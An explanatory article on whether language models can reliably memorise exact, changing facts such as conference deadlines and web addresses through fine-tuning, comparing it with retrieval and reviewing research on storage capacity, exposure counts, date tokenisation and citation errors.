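# Can a language model memorise dates, URLs and other changing facts through fine-tuning alone?

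## What it means to memorise a changing fact through fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining, a long first round of training on text from before some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of texts or question-answer pairs. People often use it when they want a model to state something private or newer than the cutoff without looking it up each time.

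How well a model can memorise a fact through fine-tuning depends a good deal on the fact. For a hard case, suppose a yearly conference announces that submissions are due on 12 March. Some weeks later the organisers extend the deadline to 26 March and rebuild their website, which changes the address of the instructions page. Someone who fine-tuned a model on the first announcement now wants it to give the new date and address exactly, and closed-book, meaning without documents or search.

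### How a fact gets into the weights

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words or numbers. After "Submissions are due on 26", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "March" should get a high one if the model has memorised the date. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and even a small model has about a billion.

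The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the real token more likely. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, write it in the usual form:

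$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss can fall most on the tokens the model predicted badly. In the sentence about the deadline, the badly predicted token is "26", and repeated training makes it more likely in that position.

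This procedure spreads the change in the deadline over weights that the model also uses to answer questions about other conferences, other dates and everything else. Ordinary training has no equivalent of a database cell that holds only the deadline and can be overwritten.

Continued pretraining uses this same objective on plain documents, here the announcement and perhaps some news posts about it. The scale varies enormously. Yang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, cut into chunks of 1,000 tokens. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models of one to eight billion weights on web pages from after each model's cutoff, with 6 billion tokens in the smaller of their two collections. As Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, the learning rate, which sets the size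 of each nudge, usually has to be much lower than in the original pretraining, or the model loses what it had already learned.

Training on question-answer pairs needs someone to write the questions first, for instance "When are submissions due?" with the answer "26 March". The model reads both, but only the answer counts towards the loss. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) has the formula, with $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the answer's tokens:

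$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

That puts all of the training signal on the value, whereas in a page-long announcement the date is a handful of tokens among several hundred. But the model then learns the value as the reply to particular questions. A better score may also come partly from learning the format of the test, a worry that Yang and colleagues raise about the method in general. The worry applies to their own experiment, because their question-answer model scored best on the 2024 events but picked one of four options through an added classification layer and never had to write an answer.

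LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is often listed as another type of fine-tuning. That is a little misleading, because LoRA determines which weights are trained, not what text they are trained on, and it works with both documents and question-answer pairs. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. Where the original model uses a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one uses $W + BA$, with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. The width of $B$ is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 $W$, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072.

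A LoRA adapter can store facts despite its small size. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA at a sufficient rank matched full training, and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a range of conditions in which the two perform similarly. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which trained a model on industrial technical reports, found no significant change with LoRA but a rise in accuracy from 28.5% to 42% after training all the weights. Its explanation, that LoRA aligns behaviour and cannot affect knowledge, is too strong given the other two results. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a typical adapter for a model of 7 billion weights would have room for about 10 megabytes. That is many times the size of a conference calendar, so the trouble with the deadline is not a lack of space.

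### Looking the fact up instead

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A program searches an external store for the relevant record and adds what it finds to the prompt alongside the user's question. The model then uses that prompt to generate an answer.

The search step often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's developer notebook *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022) cuts a few hundred Wikipedia articles into short sections and computes an embedding for each. For each question, it computes an embedding, ranks the sections by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and pastes the closest sections into the message. If the conference deadline moves, somebody edits one record, and the next answer can use the new date.

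Looking the fact up can still go wrong. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* warns that the search may return the wrong text, or so much irrelevant text that it obscures the right one, and that a model can also misuse the right text. And if nobody edits the record when the date changes, the system will keep returning 12 March.

### Where the usual advice comes from

Developers who ask how to give a model new facts often hear that they should use retrieval and keep fine-tuning for other things. One much-repeated source is an OpenAI notebook dated 10 June 2022 and later revised. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted its key passage on 15 April 2023 and credited it to Ted Sanders of OpenAI. According to the passage, fine-tuning suits "specialized tasks or styles" and "is less reliable for factual recall". Sanders compares fine-tuning to studying a week before an exam, in which the student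 may forget details or misremember them. He compares putting the text into the prompt to taking the exam with open notes.

The notebook offers this analogy without measurements. Ovadia and colleagues published some later that year, and retrieval did better than fine-tuning. The main drawback of retrieval listed in the notebook is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In an April 2023 copy of *Question answering using embeddings-based search*, the highest limit listed is 32,768 tokens. The later version lists models that take 128,000, so this drawback has shrunk, but the wording of the advice hasn't changed.

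People have also repeated the claim in a stronger form. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning myths / OpenAI documentation*, one participant cites the notebook and sums it up as "Fine-tuning is not knowledge." Sanders made the weaker, more defensible claim that fine-tuning is "less reliable".

OpenAI has since archived the notebook with a warning that it may be outdated. Its current guidance makes the same distinction more carefully. In *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, OpenAI tells developers to change what is in the prompt when the model lacks knowledge, has out-of-date knowledge or needs proprietary information, and to work on the model itself when format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent. A moved deadline makes the model's knowledge out of date. OpenAI's *Model optimization* likewise assigns up-to-the-minute information to the prompt and lists classification, translation and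 fixed formats among the good uses of fine-tuning.

Retrieval doesn't help with every task. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 corrected Icelandic sentences and was scored from 0 to 100 on how similar its corrections were to a reference. It scored 70 with three examples in the prompt and 87 after fine-tuning on a thousand. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 83, because the model already had the skill and the extra text was noise.

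OpenAI is also ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its deprecations page, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. The closure is weak evidence about whether the method works. Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, and Öncel and colleagues used only these models.

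### Exactness and volatility

"Less reliable" leaves open what goes wrong. The conference runs into two difficulties that people tend to lump together.

One requirement is exactness. "Some time in March" shows a fair grasp of the conference but doesn't help an author with a paper to submit. The model produces the value token by token, and every token has to be right. Suppose the new address takes 20 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.98. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it gets the whole address right about two times in three, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Understanding the conference helps very little, because nothing about its subject or history implies 26 rather than 25. A wrong address also looks as plausible as the right one, so a reader can't tell it is wrong without trying it.

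The other problem is volatility. The answer "12 March" was correct when the model learned it, but it became stale, or out of date, when the deadline was extended, even though no weights changed. The weights don't record when a fact stops being true. The old date may also appear more often in the training data than the new one, because mailing lists and calendars copied the first announcement more widely than the extension. The data also contains deadlines from earlier years, all correct at the time and stated in nearly the same words.

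In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared changeable and permanent facts in six language models and consistently found differences in the models' confidence, internal representations and responses to updates. They hypothesised that changeable facts are easier to update. If this holds for deadlines, it would help with updating them but would not make the model's recall more exact.

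Some facts must be exact but never change, such as a serial number. The name of a head of government does change, but the model has usually met the name thousands of times and can spell it. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests these two difficulties separately. It uses an artificial phone book to test whether an adapter can store arbitrary entries, and a set of altered facts to test whether it can revise something the model already holds. The deadline and the address must be exact and can also change, so a good result on either experiment alone would be encouraging but would not show that fine-tuning can handle them.

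### Five tests

Ovadia and colleagues propose that a model knows a fact if it answers questions about it accurately and consistently and can tell true statements about it from false ones. They test this with multiple-choice questions and count any score above random guessing as some knowledge. That threshold is reasonable for a school subject but too low for a deadline, so "reliably" here means passing all five of the following tests, which apply equally to a system that looks the fact up.

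1. The value is exact. The model writes "26 March", and every character that matters in the address is right. Multiple-choice and true/false results cannot show this, which rules out the main scores of Yang, Öncel and Ovadia and their colleagues as direct evidence. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counts an update as learned when the new answer scores highest in a fixed set of candidates, and a model could pass that and still write something else when left to write freely. The evidence that bears on exactness comes from work on how often a model must see a fact, on dates and numbers that come out slightly wrong, and on training models to produce URLs and other identifiers.

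2. The value survives rewording. A model trained on "When are submissions due?" should also cope with "Is 20 March too late to send my paper?" If it demonstrably has the date stored and still misses the second question, that is a recall failure. Experiments that train on one wording and ask in another bear on this test.

3. The value is the current one: 26 March, and neither 12 March nor last year's date. Here the relevant experiments are those that replace an old fact with a new one and check which of the two comes out.

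4. Other facts are unharmed. Averages can hide the damage, so Öncel and colleagues count the questions that go from wrong to right (acquisition) separately from those that go from right to wrong (forgetting). For one of their models, OLMo2-7B, 25.3% of the true/false questions about later news went from wrong to right and 13.1% went the other way, inside a net gain of 12.2 points. Guessing accounts for some of the traffic in both directions, since a coin gets half of such questions right. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* checks untouched facts by free answers before and after the update, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That is fine for names, but it would wave through a web address with its dots and slashes missing. Studies of forgetting after fine-tuning bear on this test.

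5. The model declines when it does not know. If the organisers have not yet announced next year's deadline, a confident date is a hallucination, a false answer stated as if known. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, the company advises that each training example contain all the information the response needs, because otherwise the model may learn to make things up. A closed-book pair such as "When are submissions due?" and "26 March" breaks that rule by design, since the date appears nowhere in the question. Overdoing the cure causes its own failure: if 60% of the training answers are refusals and only 5% of real questions deserve one, OpenAI expects far too many refusals. Experiments that count invented answers before and after fine-tuning bear on this test.

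## How much a model can store and how often it must see a fact

The 10-megabyte estimate for a LoRA adapter suggests that a fine-tuned model has enough capacity, though a lack of it could explain why a model answers 25 March when the deadline is 26 March. Even ample capacity is of little use if the model must see each fact a thousand times to learn it. Researchers have measured both capacity and the number of exposures needed, at first in small models trained from scratch and in 2026 in fine-tuned models as well.

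### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A value picked at random from $N$ possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits. A day of the year carries about 8.5 bits, or about 5 if the month is already known. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possibilities and carries about 16 bits. A random 11-character identifier carries 66 bits if each character can be any of 64 symbols, since each character carries 6. Most web addresses carry less than a random string of the same length, because much of an address is predictable.

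The same unit measures what a model has stored. If the model gives the right value a probability of $p$, it has stored

$$\log_2 N + \log_2 p$$

bits of it. For the birth date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 67,200 dates has stored nothing, one that gives the right date a probability of 0.5 has stored 15 bits, and one that is certain of it has stored all 16. This is the training loss in different units: the 0.7 that a token with a probability of 0.5 adds to the loss is one bit.

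### Bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted bits this way for invented people. Each person had one of those 67,200 birth dates, plus a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, which came to 47.6 bits without the name. A program turned these into short biographies, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights from scratch on up to 10 million of these people and nothing else. Because the values were random, a model could get them right only by storing them.

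They also controlled the number of exposures, meaning how many times the model saw a given fact in training, in any wording. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the models' storage peaked at about 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width, and none got above 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1. These figures are for models given as many facts as they could hold. When the facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per weight, models with 1,000 exposures got nearly all of them right. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

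Other experiments give different rates. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. At that rate, a model with 7 million weights and a training set just large enough to fill it would be trained on each string more than 50,000 times, so the higher rate comes with far more repetition. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured only 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. They used sequences of 100 random zeros and ones, and the most common sequence appeared 100,000 times as often as the rarest.

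A small store of facts would fit easily at any of these rates. A thousand of the 11-character identifiers need 66,000 bits. A LoRA adapter with 10 million weights would hold 20 million bits at 2 bits per weight, about 300 times what the identifiers need, and 5 million at the lowest rate. Capacity becomes a problem at the scale of an encyclopaedia. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data.

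An adapter might still store less per weight than a whole model, because its few weights act through a large network that training cannot change. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested this with random strings like those Morris and colleagues used. On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were trainable. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the smallest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. These results support the assumption of 2 bits per weight.

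How much an adapter stores depends on which layers it is attached to. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. On the 0.5-billion-weight model, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of nearly the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* likewise found that MLP-only adapters did better at memorising phone numbers.

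### How many exposures a fact needs

Lu and colleagues come closer than Allen-Zhu and Li to the question of exact values. They took facts from a table of real companies, including founding dates and registration numbers, and trained models of up to 500 million weights to produce the value from the company's name and the attribute. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which the model could get at least 95% right, and fitted it to the number of passes $E$ through the data:

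$$C = C^* - \alpha\, e^{-\beta E}$$

Capacity rises quickly at first and levels off near its ceiling, $C^*$, after about 1,000 passes. A model given 10% more facts than $C^*$ failed to learn them all even in 3,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing accurately.

The models also used separate capacity for facts that a person could infer from others. Learning which person runs a company and which company that person runs took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The gap between two founding dates likewise took capacity beyond that used for the dates themselves. A model that has to answer both "When are submissions due?" and "How long after the abstract deadline is that?" may therefore need separate exposures to each answer.

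A minimum of 35 passes is discouraging for facts that change often, such as calendar dates. But most of these models started with random weights, and there is some reason to expect a pretrained model to learn faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that models get better at memorising with practice, even when the data have no structure to learn. The sequence of frequency rank $k$ appeared with probability proportional to $1/k$, and the number of exposures needed to memorise it fell as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.7 in 12-layer models and 0.85 in one-layer models. Rare sequences needed fewer exposures because the model learned them later in training, when it memorised more from each exposure.

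They worked out how fast this improvement must be. Suppose the number of bits stored per training step grows as $t^\beta$, so that the total by step $t$ grows as $t^{\beta+1}$. Sequence $k$ gets a share of that total proportional to $1/k$, and it needs a fixed 100 bits. It reaches them at a step proportional to $k^{1-\alpha}$, which is the number of exposures it needs divided by how often it comes up. Together these require $(1-\alpha)(\beta+1)=1$, or

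$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

which is about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer ones. At the lower value, doubling the training time makes each step store about five times as much.

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped all the sequences for new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after one exposure. However, they counted a sequence as memorised at 90% accuracy, which leaves about ten of its hundred digits wrong, and a web address with that many errors would be useless.

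### Measurements on fine-tuned models

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports the most direct test. It trained an adapter on 2,000 question-answer pairs about made-up staff records, and most of the questions contained their own answers. Planted among the pairs were secrets, random numbers that appeared only as the answer to a question about one user. Training made three passes over the data, so a secret that appeared four times in the data got 12 exposures. The first three columns below give the results for eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits each. The last column is calculated from the missing bits and gives the typical chance of getting the whole number right if the model samples each token in proportion to its probability.

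| Appearances in the data | Exposures | Bits stored | Chance of the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | about 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | about 1 in 6 |

If the missing 2.6 bits after 48 exposures are spread evenly over the eight digits, each correct digit has a probability of about 0.8. A model that always chooses the most probable token would then write the number correctly, even though the chance of sampling all eight digits correctly is only one in six. After 12 exposures, the same calculation gives 0.52 per digit, which is much less safe. These are averages, so the adapter will have stored some numbers better than others.

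Short values need fewer exposures. A two-digit code carries 6.6 bits, and the adapter had stored 5.4 of them after 12 exposures and nearly all after 48. A deadline carries 8.5 bits, which is closer to a two-digit code than to an eight-digit number. The unpredictable part of a web address carries closer to as many bits as an eight-digit number, or more.

Lack of capacity can't explain these shortfalls, including the adapter's failure to store a number it had seen three times. At 2 bits per weight, its 2.2 million weights could hold over 4 million bits, and all the eight-digit secrets together came to about 950 bits.

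*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with email addresses and phone numbers, run to find out when private data starts to leak. The researchers planted 800 values among 75,000 other training examples, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained adapters for up to three passes. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded a value and checked whether the value appeared in the output. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B produced at least half of the values that appeared 10 times (up to 30 exposures over three passes), but less than half of those that appeared less often. Gemma-3-1B needed 50 appearances to reach half, and VaultGemma-1B never reached it.

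Those models are all roughly the same size, so there is no universal number of exposures to aim for. The number also depends on how much each example changes the weights. Noor and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate in the staff-record experiment. When they also capped how far any single example could move the weights, Llama needed 50 appearances to reach half and Gemma-2 needed 20. VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with a privacy method that limits what it can learn from any one example, so it may never have had the practice at memorising that Nguyen and colleagues describe, though one model is weak evidence for that.

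If a long identifier needs about 50 exposures, a thousand records need about 50,000 training examples. Training on that many is feasible once, but when the organisers move a page, the model has been trained 50 times on the old address and not at all on the new one.

### When an adapter seems full

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* reports a result that appears to contradict all this. Adapters on models with 8 billion weights learned the artificial phone book, and their answers had to match character for character. Accuracy held up to a certain number of entries and then fell sharply, with the drop coming at fewer entries for lower-rank adapters. The paper concludes that an adapter's capacity is finite and depends on its rank.

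However, the phone numbers in that test contained too little information to fill an adapter. The largest phone book had 20,000 tokens, or about 800 entries at roughly 25 tokens each. Each phone number holds at most 33 bits, so together they hold at most about 27,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on a model of this size has about 5 million weights, which can store about 10 million bits.

The fixed amount of training is a more likely explanation. Every adapter was trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples. If each example was one entry, each entry in a 40-entry phone book got 300 exposures, but each entry in an 800-entry phone book got only 15. Recall of the eight-digit secrets was still unreliable after about that many exposures.

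How much a model memorises depends on the adapter's rank as well as the number of exposures. Higher-rank adapters memorised more entries with the same training. The extra weights seem to make each exposure more effective, so raising the rank may help even when the adapter has used almost none of its capacity.

Another test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. One large adapter failed on a phone book of 64,000 tokens, while several small adapters with the same total number of weights, each trained on a different part of the book, kept their accuracy high. However, the comparison assumed that something always picks the right small adapter for each question, which is itself a kind of lookup.

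### What counts as an exposure

The date needs to appear in the answers of the training data, not just in the questions. Only the answers in question-answer pairs count towards the loss, so, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, training never directly rewards the model for producing a value that appears only in the question. An example in which the user writes "I know the deadline is 26 March, but where do I submit?" does little to teach the date.

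Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the good ones, did even worse in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. The adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model never generated a correct eight-digit number for the program to reward.

Other text in the training mix can also make each exposure less effective. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. They suggest that a site's domain name could play the same role, since the model can learn which sources are worth memorising.

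Varying the wording of a fact in the training data takes up little or no extra storage capacity. In the same experiments, models trained on a thousand differently worded biographies of each person stored slightly more than models trained on one fixed biography repeated a thousand times, because the second group used some of their capacity to store the sentences themselves. Varied wording also strongly affects whether a model can use the fact to answer a new question.

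### Which text sticks after one pass

People who train on plain documents often make only one pass. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how much models memorise in a single pass. They trained models on a million passages of 128 tokens, then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50. They excluded passages the model could already complete before training. Pythia, with 1.4 billion weights, memorised between 0.015% of passages from ordinary web text and 4.6% of those from the emails of the energy company Enron. Fifty tokens is much longer than a date, so these rates do not carry over directly to deadlines.

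The memorised passages tended to be repetitive, unsurprising to the model beforehand and quick to learn, meaning that a single training step on one lowered its loss a lot. Borkar and colleagues could predict what the model would memorise by measuring these traits on the untrained model. Given one memorised passage and one that was not, their classifier ranked the memorised one higher at least 90% of the time for Pythia on all six kinds of text.

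They then looked for the cause of the differences. Passages that shared more phrases with Pythia's pretraining data were generally easier to learn, which fits other evidence that models are slow to learn unfamiliar facts. Whether a passage was memorised depended more on repetition within the fine-tuning data. They compared passages that were equally easy for the model and counted how often their eight-token phrases appeared elsewhere in that data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median count was 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the rest. The Enron emails fit this pattern only when longer phrases were counted, probably because so many emails share the same headers and disclaimers.

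Across five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the number of memorised passages by between 2.5 and 6.8, depending on the text. But the number was low to begin with, and a single training pass is poorly suited to memorising a new deadline. The model will easily learn the wording of the announcement, which resembles thousands of others. It can't predict the date and the new address from that wording, and it may see them only once.

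## Why exact dates and numbers come out slightly wrong

A model that has only half-learned a deadline will usually still answer with a well-formed date. If the deadline is 26 March, it may write 25 March, or the right day with the wrong year, and nothing in the answer shows the error. This happens partly because of arithmetic and partly because of the order in which models learn things.

### One token at a time

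Suppose the model has to write the deadline as "2027-03-26". It picks a first token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities given everything so far, picks the next token, and carries on to the end. The probability of the whole value is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is again the question and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. Many of the factors are close to 1. Once the model has started on this format, the hyphens are certain, and the "20" at the start of the year usually is too. Only the tokens that the context leaves undetermined lower the product much. A reply with a date, a time and a submission number might have 12 such tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.97 each time, it gets the whole reply right only about 69% of the time, since $0.97^{12} \approx 0.69$.

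Most failures will be small. If errors at different tokens were independent, about five in six wrong replies would have exactly one wrong token. These errors are hard to see in the training loss, because a correct token with a probability of 0.97 adds only 0.03 to it. To get the whole reply right 99% of the time, the model would need a probability of about 0.9992 for each correct token.

These figures assume random sampling. As with the eight-digit secrets, a program that always took the most probable token would get this reply right. Turning sampling off therefore helps when exact values are needed, but not where the model's most probable token is wrong. If that token is right at 97% of positions and the mistakes fall at random, the share of entirely correct replies is again 69%. In practice the share is probably higher, because the mistakes probably cluster in the values the model has learned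 worst.

This affects names less than numbers. After "Leon" in a painter's name, "ardo" is very likely, but any of the ten digits can follow "2027-03-2" and give a valid date.

### Plausible first, correct later

A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 on the token "26". Learning that a day of the month belongs in that position cuts the loss to about 3.4, and learning which day removes the rest. The first step reduces the loss more, and every date in the training data contributes to it, whereas only the examples about this conference push the model towards 26.

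Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this order in a model with 44 million weights. They trained it from scratch on biographies of invented people, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, and tested it on sentence templates it had not seen for the person in question. The model very quickly learned the overall distribution of birth dates, cities and employers. Its loss then plateaued for a while at the level of an ideal model with no knowledge of any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to link people to their own values only after the plateau.

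Much of the delay comes from the attention layers. At first they made little use of the person's name and relied on words such as "was born on", from which the model could produce a plausible date but not the right one. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, the new model skipped it.

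Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already finished the first phase. The model can write a plausible conference deadline before it is trained on any examples about this conference, and if its pretraining data included earlier deadlines, the date it writes may already fall in March. This makes the format reliable and the early mistakes harder to spot. Pretraining probably also shortens the plateau, since the model already has attention patterns that work for recall.

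A model can also lose a correct answer during training. *LensLapse* (2026) traced one fact through 38 saved stages of pretraining. The correct answer, "Tokyo", was the model's top choice at only 10 of them, and it lost that position for a long stretch before recovering. This is only one fact, but it is a reason to check exact values at the end of training even if they were right halfway through.

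### How tokenisers split a date

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenisers build their vocabularies by merging characters that often occur together, without regard to the calendar. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared how the tokenisers of different models split "10271606", meaning 27 October 1606:

| Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
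| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 |

In the Llama 3 version, the token "716" contains the last digit of the day and the first two digits of the year, so one wrong token could change both the day and the year.

Splitting a date into more tokens does not in itself make it harder to store. A model that gives "26" a probability of 0.9 as one token can give "2" and "6" about 0.95 each, which multiply to about 0.9. Whether the tokens line up with the day, month and year may matter more, because when they do, the model can reuse what it has learned about "03" or "2027" from other dates.

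The researchers scored each split with a date fragmentation ratio:

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

The term $s$ is 1 if the split breaks up the day, month or year, and $d$ is 1 if it loses the separators between them. $N$ is the number of tokens, and $N_b$ is the number in a clean split. The last term, $\theta$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two splits share fewer tokens. Llama 3's split of the 1606 date has as many tokens as the clean split but shares none of them, so it scores $0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40$.

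They then tested models on 6,500 questions that required finding the answer for a given date in a passage, deciding whether two differently written dates were the same, or adding and subtracting days. Accuracy tended to be lower when fragmentation was higher, by up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as those in the distant past or future. But uncommon dates are also rarer in training data, which would lower accuracy with any tokeniser. The models' accuracy ranking also doesn't closely match their fragmentation ranking. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights averaged 50% with a fragmentation ratio of 0.29, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion averaged 57% with a ratio of 0.55.

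In a larger follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between fragmentation and accuracy in English. They used 15,000 questions in five languages and adjusted the weights in the formula to match human ratings of how badly a split damages a date. In date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.17 in English, compared with −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic. They suggest that models see the fragments so often in English text that they learn to join them up. Accuracy in English correlated more strongly (0.77) with how accurately a simple linear formula could read dates from a model's internal activations. These correlations are all across about 20 models and do not establish causes.

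The two studies are compatible if fragmentation mainly causes problems for rare languages and rare dates, where training text is scarce. Neither kind of rarity applies much to an English-language deadline next March.

Both studies put the dates in the question and test what the model can work out from them, not whether it can recall a date it has stored. They show that models can treat the fragments as one date, which weakens the case that the tokeniser causes the errors. They don't show whether a model needs to see a badly split date more times in training before it can write it exactly. Testing that would require training models on the same dates in well-split and badly split formats and counting the exact answers. Meanwhile, it is easy to write the month as a word in the training data, so that no token can run from the day into the year.

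### Years as positions on a scale

If a model stored a year as a rough position on a scale, that would easily explain near misses. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found something like this in Llama 2. They asked the version with 13 billion weights for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people, and recorded the 5,120 numbers that one layer computes at the end of each name. Seven weighted combinations of those numbers predicted the year the model would give with an $R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Five of the six properties they tested this way had an $R^2$ of at least 0.79, but elevation had only 0.43.

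They then changed the model's activations to see whether its answers would change. Asked when Karl Popper was born, the unedited model correctly answered 1902. Pushing the activations further in one direction produced 1929, 1957 and 1968, and pushing them the other way produced 1882. Across 100 people they had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the year was 0.84. The changes were not always smooth, and in one test the model's answer for the population of the town of Zittau jumped from 40,000 to 10 million in a single step.

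These representations might explain the near misses, but that is an inference, and Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether the quality of the representations affects accuracy. Training may first move a person or a conference to roughly the right place on the scale, so that the model answers with a nearby value until it has learned the exact digits. The $R^2$ of 0.91 is consistent with this. It leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, so if the years had a standard deviation of 100, the typical error from the scale alone would be 30 years. The exact year has to come from something beyond those seven combinations.

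Other evidence suggests that errors need not be near misses. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit of a number separately. They also note that errors on numerical tasks are often spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around its value. If recall worked that way, a half-learned 26 March might come out as 16 or 29 March as easily as 25 or 27.

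The two findings may describe different stages of the same process. Heinzerling and Inui took their measurements at the person's name, before the model had written any digits, while Levy and Geva studied the numbers themselves. A model could hold an approximate year at the name and turn it into separate digits later. The evidence for a scale is weaker for the day of a deadline than for a year, because Bhatia and colleagues conclude from their 2026 results that models represent days and months less robustly than years.

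### One hundred citations from GPT-4.1

A citation is a good test of exact recall because some parts of it appear often online and others rarely. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without access to a search engine, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked the 100 citations by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 described papers that do not exist, and 68 described real papers but had at least one detail wrong.

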